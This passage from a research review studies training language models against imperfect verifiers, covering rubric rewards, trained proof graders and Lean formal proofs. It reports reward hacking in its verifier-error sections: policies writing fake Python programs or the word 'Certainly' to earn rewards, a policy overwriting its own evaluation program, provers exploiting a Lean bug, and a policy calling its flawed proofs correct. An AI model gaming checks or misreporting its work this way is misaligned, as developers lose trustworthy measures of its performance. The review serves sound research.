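For stories, most of the gain on this measure came from comparing them in pairs, but pairwise comparison made little difference for health advice, where most of the gain came from adding criteria gradually. Motwani and colleagues suggest this is because a judge can score a criterion such as "mentions the side effects" reliably on its own, whereas "has a clear plot" is more meaningful when the judge can compare two stories. The same rubric method needed a different improvement for each task, which fits the several-kinds view better than a single scale of verification cost.

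Training with a separate rubric for each HealthBench question improved performance by 13.5% and 10.5%. Training with thirteen general criteria did at least as well and takes less work, because a developer can write the criteria once and use them for every question.

### How far the boundary has moved

These experiments count against the strongest version of the two-camp view, in which training without an exact check produces no lasting improvement. The evidence is clearest for tasks where a good reference answer exists or where someone can check individual claims. Those tasks were hard to verify mostly because checking took a lot of work or because good answers could be worded in many ways. On both the gradient view and the several-kinds view, we should expect to overcome such obstacles.

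The evidence for writing is more mixed. The fixed rubric stopped helping within a few hundred steps, much as DeepSeek's experience suggests. Rubric Curriculum RL then kept improving for more than three times the 400 steps to which DeepSeek limited its preference rewards. Improvement lasted longer with a better reward, as the gradient view predicts. But the run was tiny compared with training on mathematics. Even if each step used eight prompts with eight stories each, its 1,300 steps would produce about 83,000 rollouts, less than 2% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's total.

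Most of the policies were also small, with 14 billion parameters or fewer, though JEPO's largest had 70 billion. A small model makes obvious mistakes that a judge can easily notice, so its early gains may be the easiest ones. Rubric Curriculum RL's results don't show this problem getting worse with size, since the win rate rose from 54.6% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 75.2% for the largest, but those rates compare each model with its own version before training. Qwen3-4B trained with this method won only 40.0% of comparisons with the untrained Qwen3-8B, up from 12.1% before training, so a developer would still have got better stories by switching to the next larger model.

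Models or automatic tests graded all of these results except the human comparison of stories. For creative writing, the result depended on the grading method. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the stories from Rubric Curriculum RL in 59.2% of direct comparisons, but when it scored stories one at a time against a rubric, it gave the trained model 40.0 out of 100 and the original model 40.8.

It is also unclear what would happen after step 1,300. The method kept working by adding a new criterion before the policy could over-optimise the old ones, and by then it had used all 13. A longer run would need a person or model to keep finding new criteria that matter to readers and that the frozen judge can still assess.

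## Mathematical proofs: how one kind of task became cheaper to check

Mathematics usually comes first on lists of verifiable tasks, but the label originally applied only to problems whose final answer a program could compare with an answer key. Mathematicians mostly write proofs, which have no final number to compare. At the start of 2025, only an expert could reliably grade a proof written in ordinary prose. By the end of 2026, developers had trained models to grade such proofs, and other models could often translate the proofs into a language that a computer checks step by step.

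### Why right answers were not enough

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) reports that rewarding correct final answers took language models from poor scores to near the maximum on competitions such as the AIME within about a year. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model can extend a pattern from a few small cases and earn the full reward without showing that the pattern holds. The paper reports that models trained this way still often wrote invalid proofs and, when grading proofs, often accepted ones with obvious logical flaws.

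The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, tests the missing skill because its six problems require full written proofs. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had reached gold-medal level by solving five of the six problems in ordinary mathematical prose. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, described OpenAI's result as progress on hard-to-verify tasks, since such proofs run to several pages and take experts hours to grade.

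Critics disputed that description because anyone can in principle translate a proof into a formal language and let a program check it. They suspected that the training had exploited this property, which most hard-to-verify tasks lack. DeepMind's AlphaProof had reached silver-medal level a year earlier by writing formal proofs, which suggested that an Olympiad medal did not require general skill. Defenders answered that Brown only meant proofs were much harder to verify than numerical answers, and that OpenAI's earlier models had been much better at numerical problems than at proofs.

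Both sides were partly right, because they were describing different obstacles. Grading an Olympiad proof was expensive, but competent graders rarely disagree about whether a proof is valid, and they don't have to wait years to find out. The medals are therefore evidence of progress on tasks that are expensive to check, but much weaker evidence of progress on tasks where the verdict comes late or experts disagree.

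### A trained grader for written proofs

DeepSeek published one method in detail that November. For DeepSeekMath-V2, it trained a reward model to grade proofs and kept retraining it, although ten months earlier it had rejected learned reward models for reasoning tasks.

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and had mathematicians grade a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound one with minor errors or gaps scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scored 0. They then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier that lists a proof's faults and gives it a score, without seeing a reference solution. If the response had the right format, the verifier's reward was

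1 − |s′ − s|

where *s′* is the verifier's score and *s* is the expert's.

Under this reward, a verifier that correctly gives a bad proof 0 earns the full reward even if the faults it lists are not real. The researchers therefore added *meta-verification*, a check on the verifier's criticism. Experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses, and the researchers trained a second model on those grades to judge whether the faults were real and justified the score. When they multiplied the verifier's reward by the second model's rating, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the second model. The verifier's proof scores stayed just as accurate.

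The verifier then supplied the reward for a policy that writes proofs. The policy tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find a flaw, so the researchers also made it assess each proof and rewarded it for honesty:

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of self-score) × (quality of self-criticism)

If the self-criticism is of perfect quality, the rewards are:

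| Proof | Policy's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1.00 |
| Correct | 0 | 0.76 |
| Minor errors | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 1 | 0 |

A policy that can't find a correct proof therefore does better by admitting it, and better still by repairing the faults it has found.

As the policy improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts needed longer to label them. Shao and colleagues replaced most of that work with repeated automated checks. The verifier analysed each new proof several times, and whenever it reported a fault, several further checks tested whether the fault was real, with the outcome decided by vote. A proof got a low score if enough of its harshest analyses were confirmed this way, and a score of 1 if no reported fault was confirmed. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to an expert.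 In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with those of experts in quality checks.

Repeating the analysis works if the verifier sometimes detects the flaw. If one analysis has a 20% chance of catching it, 16 independent analyses have a 97% chance of catching it at least once. But if the verifier never detects that kind of flaw, all 16 will miss it, and the wrong label will go into the verifier's next round of training.

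Mathematicians graded the final competition proofs, so those results don't depend on the verifier's assessments. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates, where the best human scored 90. The system replaced much of the experts' checking time with a great deal of computation. For each of the hardest problems, it began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 analyses, and then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds.

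This is good evidence that a learned judge can train a policy on difficult reasoning, which DeepSeek's earlier experience had put in doubt. The judge needed expert grades to start from, a check on its criticisms, and retraining as the policy changed.

### What Lean checks and what it costs

A formal proof can be checked without anyone having to judge the argument. In Lean, the language most mathematicians use for formal proofs, someone writes a precise statement of the theorem and then its proof. A small program called the *kernel* checks the proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that Lean's developers recommend also running proofs through several independent checkers, because trusting one program is risky. A bug in one checker is unlikely to be in the others.

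Most of the work comes before the check. A proof in prose leaves out steps that a trained reader can fill in, but a proof in Lean must include all of them. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning with Formal/Informal Statements* (2025) estimates that someone familiar with Lean would need several months to write proofs for every problem in miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition-style problems. Proofs also depend on definitions and earlier theorems already written in Lean. A presentation by Lean (2026) reports that Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, has more than 270,000 theorems from over 750 contributors. Once the proofs are written, checking them takes little effort. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that one checker can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

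AI now does much of the work of writing formal proofs. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model verify their own results. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who published the post on his blog, Xena, added that he probably wouldn't have believed it in 2024. Very long proofs can still strain the hardware. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) describes how Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at 13 million lines of generated Lean code that proved Fermat's Last Theorem. His computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

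In 2026 AI also became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, including Lean's kernel, and Lean's developers wrote up two rounds of such bugs that August. Claude, Anthropic's model, then wrote a new checker, con-leche, under Breitner's supervision. It also wrote a proof that con-leche accepts only consistent mathematics, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. This fits the argument that better models will make more kinds of checks trustworthy, although here they first exposed weaknesses in existing checkers.

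### The Riemann hypothesis and 722 manuscripts

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function that encodes the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as a four-page note and Lean code, with no paper. The code ran to about 17 million lines, which would take more than six months to read without a break at one line a second.

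The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They first confirmed that the formal statement was right. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that produced the statement more than a year before the proof was certified. Dozens of people then compiled the code without errors. Two programs confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved exactly matched Mathlib's statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

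Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran a separate check on university servers. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Five days after the original release, a group at Anthropic posted a version with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Six checkers accepted it in a five-hour run. Alpöge and Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation of it, and nobody had to read millions of lines to establish that.

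OpenAI's release the month before shows the difference a formal proof makes. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results from an internal model on 6 October, and the company posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. Lean's kernel rejects arguments broken by this kind of error. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did.

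A Lean proof that passes the kernel's check proves its formal statement. But Buzzard wrote on Xena on 12 November that, for many of OpenAI's papers, nobody had yet run every test needed to confirm that the code compiled and proved the right theorem, though he had no reason to expect any test to fail. Roughly 400 other manuscripts had no Lean code, so people had to check them in other ways. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 14 more that had needed repairs, which they consider normal in frontier mathematics. They estimated very roughly that each result had used $100 to $1,000 of computing. At that price, a model can easily produce proofs faster than experts can read them.

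These releases are direct evidence that checking proofs now takes less effort, but weaker evidence about training, because a formal check can confirm a finished proof even if the model that wrote it was never rewarded using formal checks.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena gives a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3. This is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

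Sometimes the formal statement isn't meant to be the main result. According to Xena, for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. The code therefore doesn't confirm the main result, and OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did.

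The Riemann hypothesis was easy in this respect because a trusted library already contained its statement. Stating the Hodge conjecture took more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. Axiom, a company, has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom had managed to prove it. A mistake in the list would probably have made the theorem false.

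Such mistakes are common in the collections of formal problems used to test AI systems. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, which produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings, such as that a formula might divide by zero, which Lean treats as giving 0. The total also counts copies of the same benchmark separately, so it isn't an error rate. But 398 findings came with machine-checkable evidence of a definite defect, such as a counterexample.

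*Ground False* examined 367 statements from one benchmark, ProofNet, and found that 204 (56%) did not faithfully express the original problem, including 104 that were false. These are benchmark problems, many of them older translations, so the rate may not apply to a carefully prepared theorem.

In training, a false statement wastes attempts because every rollout fails. A statement with contradictory assumptions does more harm, because anything follows from a contradiction and the policy can earn the full reward with a trivial proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that defective statements distorted test scores in both directions. Two AI provers solved none of 20 defective problems, but after the researchers corrected the statements, one solved three and the other solved two. Other statements had been accidentally weakened, which made scores too high.

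They also found a bug in the software around the kernel. It let one Lean command report success even when no proof had passed the normal check. At least three published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained with reinforcement learning, relied on the bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it.

Translating problems into Lean remains a problem even when models do well on translation and proof separately. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, measured how often a system could read a problem in ordinary language, translate it into Lean and prove it. Published models had scored 97% on translation and 69% on proof. If failures at the two steps were independent, a system doing both should succeed about 67% of the time. The best result was about 36%, and the researchers traced much of the difference to mismatches between the formal and informal statements.

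### Solving problems and understanding them

Mathematicians may value understanding more than a correct proof of the intended theorem. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could solve major problems, but called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In their view, famous problems were useful goals because people usually needed new ideas to solve them, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. The medallists feared that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could damage this process.

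In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. But he argues that standards of understanding have changed before, for example when computers began to assist with proofs. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs, as they already do with human proofs too long for any one person to absorb.

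The Riemann proof shows how different checking a proof can be from explaining it. By 22 November, the day after the certification, Rubinstein had used several AI models to draft a 265-page guide to the argument, but the guide still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove outright. The Lean code settles whether the theorem is true, but no kernel can check whether an explanation helps a reader understand the proof. A developer could reward shorter proofs, but a short proof can still be hard to understand. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about AI but warn that formalising everything as quickly as possible would probably do lasting damage.

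### What the case supports

An exact checker was not enough to bring formal proofs into wide use. The Lean project began in 2013, but for years few people used it because writing a formal proof took so much work. The large change came when models could write the proofs. Someone who divides tasks into two kinds can answer that proofs were verifiable all along, which is true in principle, but this would not have helped a developer in 2013 predict when training on proofs would become practical.

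The gradient view explains the timing better, since the check became easier to use and more proofs came within reach. It's less clear how much of the improvement in AI mathematics came from easier checks. Stronger models got better at both finding proofs and writing them in Lean during the same period, so the two improvements could have a common cause.

Mathematics was also an unusually favourable case, because the main obstacle to checking proofs was the effort it took, and volunteers had spent years building a large library in a formal language. Some software can be checked in the same way, because developers can specify exactly what a program must do and prove that it does it. But Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that the team that verified seL4, the core of an operating system, had to revise the formal specification many times before it matched the behaviour they intended. No formal language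 can be used to prove that a legal brief is persuasive or a research plan is promising. DeepSeek's trained proof grader is the closer precedent for such work, but it could be trained only because mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a flaw.

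## How much verifier error training can tolerate

Most verifiers are less reliable than Lean's kernel, so developers need to know how many wrong verdicts a training run can tolerate. If the gradient view is right, results should get a little worse with each extra mistake. If training instead works until the error rate reaches some threshold and then fails, that threshold divides verifiers into two kinds. It would then matter whether verifiers for mathematics and code fall on one side of it and those for writing and advice on the other.

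### How often verifiers are wrong

Gupta and Joshi collected measured error rates in their survey. Programs that match answers against a key err mostly by rejecting correct answers. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but on average they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers. One audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct, most often written in a different notation, format or language.

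Unit tests mostly make the opposite error and pass faulty programs, since a few tests can't catch every fault. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, 80 times as many tests, models' measured success rates fell by as much as 28.9%. New tests can also be too strict. In another study, language models wrote tests to close such gaps, and 61.9% of the time the new tests wrongly rejected a known good solution.

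LLM judges tend to accept answers they should reject, and a policy can lead some of them to approve empty answers. Adding judges helps less than expected because they make similar mistakes. In one study, a panel of nine leading models was worth only about two independent votes.

### What random errors leave of the signal

Let α be the false-positive rate, the share of bad answers that the verifier passes, and let β be the false-negative rate, the share of good answers that it rejects. A single number combines them:

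J = 1 − α − β

Statisticians call this Youden's index. J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that tosses a coin or passes everything. If J is negative, the verifier is more likely to pass a bad answer than a good one.

J can be very different from accuracy. If 90% of a policy's answers are right, a verifier that passes every answer is 90% accurate, but the policy learns nothing from it.

Suppose the errors are random, in the sense that the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the answer is good. A bad answer then earns α on average, and a good one earns 1 − β, which is the same as α + J. If *r\** is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, the average reward is

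α + J r\*

If a share *s* of the rollouts in a group are good, the group's average reward is α + J s. GRPO subtracts the group average from each reward, which leaves

(α + J r\*) − (α + J s) = J (r\* − s)

The constant α cancels because every rollout receives it. A perfect verifier would leave r\* − s, so random errors multiply the expected signal by J. As long as J is positive, the expected signal still has the correct sign.

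For example, let α be 0.2 and β be 0.3, so that J is 0.5. Bad rollouts then get an average reward of 0.2, and good ones get 0.7. If two rollouts in eight are good, the expected group average is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.325. Good rollouts average 0.375 above it and bad ones 0.125 below it. With a perfect verifier, the differences would be 0.75 and 0.25, twice as large.

GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so the expected gap between good and bad rollouts in a large group is J/σ. In the example, that gap falls by slightly more than half, from 2.31 to 1.07, because the errors also increase σ.

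These values follow from the error rates that Gupta and Joshi report for three mathematics verifiers. MATH-500 is a widely used set of 500 competition problems. The figures for the reward model come from a different set, where researchers made the bad answers by corrupting good ones.

| Verifier | Bad answers passed | Good answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
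| LLM verifier, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

### Learning above zero, collapse below it

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors should do over a whole training run. In the simplest version of their model, the policy gives a bad answer with probability *p*, which changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

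where η is the learning rate. Everything after the minus sign except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. Above zero, bad answers die out. At zero nothing changes on average, and below zero bad answers take over. The size of J affects only the speed, and Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes roughly twice as many steps when J is 0.5.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems. The verifier ran real tests and then randomly changed some of the verdicts. The untrained model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems at the first attempt. After 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs, the results were:

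| J | Bad answers passed | Good answers rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

When J is above zero, the gains shrink fairly smoothly as it falls, as the gradient view predicts. There is a sharp break at zero, but none of the verifiers measured above has a J close to zero.

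In the two rows with a J of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. The formula suggests this is because, when a policy solves only about 13% of problems, a verifier that passes 70% of bad answers rewards many of them, which increases σ. J/σ is then 0.68, compared with 1.55 for the verifier that rejects 70% of good answers. The formula assumes large groups. In groups of eight, the difference is smaller because the strict verifier often rejects every rollout.

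The experiment ended while the noisy runs were still behind, so it doesn't establish that noisy training eventually catches up. It also left out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Rad and colleagues show that with this penalty, the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower J moves that point towards worse answers. So random errors can lower the final result as well as delay it.

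### Flipping the reward for whole questions

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics problems and flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, so that right answers to those questions earned 0 and wrong answers earned 1. The model's score on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with no rewards flipped. When they flipped the rewards for 50% of the questions, training failed.

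Flipping 40% of verdicts gives a J of 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. Out of every ten questions, six push the policy in the right direction and four in the wrong one, so the net push is still in the right direction. That may be enough for a model that learns the task quickly.

Lv and colleagues suspected that the policy was mostly learning to use abilities it already had. To test this, they ignored the answers and rewarded phrases such as "First, I need to". The score peaked at 70.21%, then fell as the policy kept reconsidering its work until it ran out of room to answer. The tolerance may therefore depend as much on the model as on reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi report that in the same series of experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of questions had flipped rewards. With J at 0.4, the errors should only have slowed its learning.

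Other work also finds that tolerance depends on what the model can already do. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), a Qwen model did reasonably well at mathematics after training on unreliable rewards, while a Llama model gained little. Neither improved reliably on hard logic puzzles.

Some of the apparent tolerance may come from memorized problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which models saw the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The related model Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated calculations that it could not have seen. Correct rewards improved it steadily, but random or incorrect rewards produced at most small, unstable gains.

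Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested flips on programming exercises from MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. When the flips applied to whole groups of rollouts, Qwen3-8B's average score stayed within about one point of the clean run's 89.0% at flip rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. It fell substantially at 40%. With only 90 test problems, the data are compatible with a loss of up to 2.9 points at a 20% flip rate.

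The distribution of errors also mattered. At a flip rate of 10%, Plesner and colleagues got a best score of 89.1% when they flipped whole groups, 86.4% when they flipped single rollouts and 85.4% when they flipped individual test results, although J is 0.8 in all three cases. Flipping a whole group reverses its comparisons but leaves other groups unchanged, whereas flipping single rollouts would put at least one wrong verdict in 57% of groups of eight. Lv and colleagues had expected flips of single rollouts to do less harm. Most of these settings had only one or two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

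### Answer keys with the wrong answer

When an answer key is wrong, the same wrong answer earns the reward every time the question comes up, so the error is not random. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that earlier work underestimated the damage from such errors. They found that at least 16% of a set of supposedly wrong answer keys were correct, either because a problem had several valid answers or because the original checker had missed an equivalent one.

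After removing those, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems whose answer keys were all wrong, each one a mistake the model itself had made. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct keys, and about as well as when the reward depended only on putting the answer in a box. As the share of wrong keys rose from 10% to 100%, the average drop in score across benchmarks grew steadily from 1.5 to 9.8 points.

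These results are closer to those of Lv and colleagues than the papers' titles suggest. Zhu and Kang's model lost about 3 points on MATH-500 with half of the keys wrong, and Lv and colleagues' model lost 3.8 points with 40% of questions flipped. A wrong key has no effect if no rollout gives its answer, but it does harm when the policy is already prone to that mistake, so keys based on a model's own mistakes are a demanding test.

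Models again differ in how much error they tolerate. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced answer keys with each model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new problems even when nearly all the keys were wrong, while Llama models earned high rewards but did worse on new problems. Some of the Qwen gains may have come from learning the answer format, as they did for Zhu and Kang's model.

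Wrong answer keys are common in real data too. Zhu and Kang found errors in 372 of 600 questions sampled from BIRD, a collection in which models turn ordinary questions into database queries, and corrected them. Training on the original sample instead of the corrected one lowered accuracy by 5% to 12% across five models. People would call this task verifiable because a program can score the queries exactly, but the program was comparing answers with a faulty key.

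### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues studied verifier errors that depend on some feature of the response. They trained two models to do sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these sums perfectly, so the researchers could plant errors in the training reward and still measure true accuracy. One faulty verifier passed every response that contained the word "python", whether or not its answer was correct.

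Each run lasted 500 steps, and each step used 64 new questions with four rollouts per question. The table gives the share of test questions each model then answered correctly on the first attempt. The untrained models' scores were measured with the same degree of randomness as in training.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| (untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
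| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic rejections mostly delayed improvement, since the policy could learn to avoid whatever the verifier rejected. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so almost nothing earned a reward at first. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then got better at the sums.

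Training plateaued when the verifier accepted near misses. By about step 50, it was passing nearly every wrong answer, so most groups gave no training signal. Rewarding the word "Certainly" had a similar effect. The policy learned to put the word before its ordinary working, and once it did this every time, it earned the full reward whether or not the sum was right.

With "python", the policy instead learned to write something that looked like a Python program, followed by an invented result. Such a response always received a reward of 1, whereas actual arithmetic received 1 only when the answer was right, which at first was about one time in five. Training therefore replaced the arithmetic with fake programs, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

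### Why the starting error rate did not predict the outcome

Suppose 5% of wrong answers contain "python" at the start. This verifier never rejects a right answer, so β is 0 and J is 0.95, better than any of the measured verifiers above. As the policy learns to use the word, α rises towards 1 and J falls towards 0. J never becomes negative, so the rule for random errors would never predict a collapse. The rule treats all wrong answers alike, but here some wrong answers received far more reward than others, and the policy could learn to produce them.

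Egashira and colleagues found that the damage depended largely on how common the triggering behaviour was at the start and whether it went with right answers. They measured the latter by averaging the true advantage, as a perfect verifier would assign it, over the responses containing the trigger. They then trained 51 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of them show the pattern:

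| Phrase that earns the reward | Responses containing it at the start | Average true advantage | True accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

A common phrase that tended to appear with wrong answers led to collapse. In the first row, the policy ended up repeating its instructions instead of solving the problem. "Let me verify" was also associated with wrong answers, but it was rarer, and the policy stopped using it as it learned to do the sums. Phrases associated with right answers spread along with the correct working and led to a plateau.

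One comparison shows even more directly that a verifier's starting error rate doesn't predict how well training will go. The researchers took the verifier that passed near misses and halved its accepted range, so that it passed only answers on one side of the correct value. The new verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but training against it went worse, particularly for OLMo. A plausible reason is that one-sided errors push the policy to guess consistently too high or too low.

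When the verifier wrongly rewarded "python" only 80% of the time, training no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the policy didn't exploit the trigger at all. Using the perfect verifier at one step in ten was enough that most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it at every other step. A developer who can run only a few exact checks could therefore save some runs but not others.

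The task was simple and the triggers were artificial, although a 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Gupta and Joshi describe less artificial cases. In one, policies had to find a general rule for each logic puzzle, but a fixed program checked only whether their answers gave the right labels for the listed examples. The policies learned to just list the labels, and from about step 250 the reward and the true quality diverged. In another, the policy could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. It did so in 99.9% of attempts, and its real success rate ended at 1.2%.

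### Leaky tests that did little harm

Not every systematic error harms training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared two ways of rewarding a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 MBPP exercises. One required the model to pass the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other required it to pass a separate set of about 105. Zhang registered the main comparison and the criteria for judging it before the training runs, then trained five models each way for 400 steps.

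The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training than the larger test set. But the models trained with the larger set scored only 0.20 points higher on exercises that neither group had trained on, and the difference was unlikely to exceed 0.75 points. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests and judged about 48% of them to be wrong. Many of the rest had failed because of faults in the extra tests.

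The policy was rewarded for some wrong programs but didn't learn to write more of them. They made up 14.5% of all rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake. This is probably because each gap in the tests was specific to one exercise. A mistake that lets a wrong program pass the tests for sorting a list doesn't help it pass the tests for finding prime numbers, whereas the word "python" worked on every sum.

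Training improved both groups by less than 3 points over the untrained model, so a loss of 0.75 points would still be around a third of the gain. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer runs, which might lead to exploits that these models didn't find.

Zhang also drew 16 programs per exercise from the model before training and counted how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This count predicted well which exercises would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But the method requires a better set of tests, and it can find only the mistakes that the model already makes before training.

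### Verifiers that get worse as the policy improves

A verifier can become less reliable as the policy gets stronger and its mistakes get subtler, even without a trigger to exploit. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a verifier without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model, but only 17% from a strong one. If the verifier also rejected 10% of right answers in both cases, J would be 0.58 for the weak model and 0.07 for the strong one. The experiment compared different models, so it is only indirect evidence of what happens as one model trains.

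When a weak judge graded medical answers against rubrics during training, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a stronger judge.

These changes help explain why a verifier's accuracy before training doesn't reliably predict how well training will work. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges with at most 81% accuracy made the policy worse, while those with at least 92% improved it. But when Lv and colleagues trained on open-ended questions, a 75% accurate reward model did nearly as well as an 85% accurate one, and only the 65% accurate one did much worse. The tasks and verifiers differed, so neither result gives a general threshold.

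The evidence also covers a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few trained a model with more than 32 billion parameters. The models at leading companies are far more capable and may be better at finding exploits.

### Where the break lies

The gradient view is mostly right about random errors. More of them mean slower learning and often a somewhat worse result, but a developer can make up part of the loss with more training. With exploitable errors, more training can make the policy worse. The two-camp view is therefore right that there is a break, but wrong about where it lies, because it falls within the tasks that people call verifiable. Training against fixed programs has made policies worse on sums, logic puzzles and code, while training against the leaky MBPP tests did not, at least for small models. The fixed story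 rubric that stopped helping after a few hundred steps looks like another plateau.

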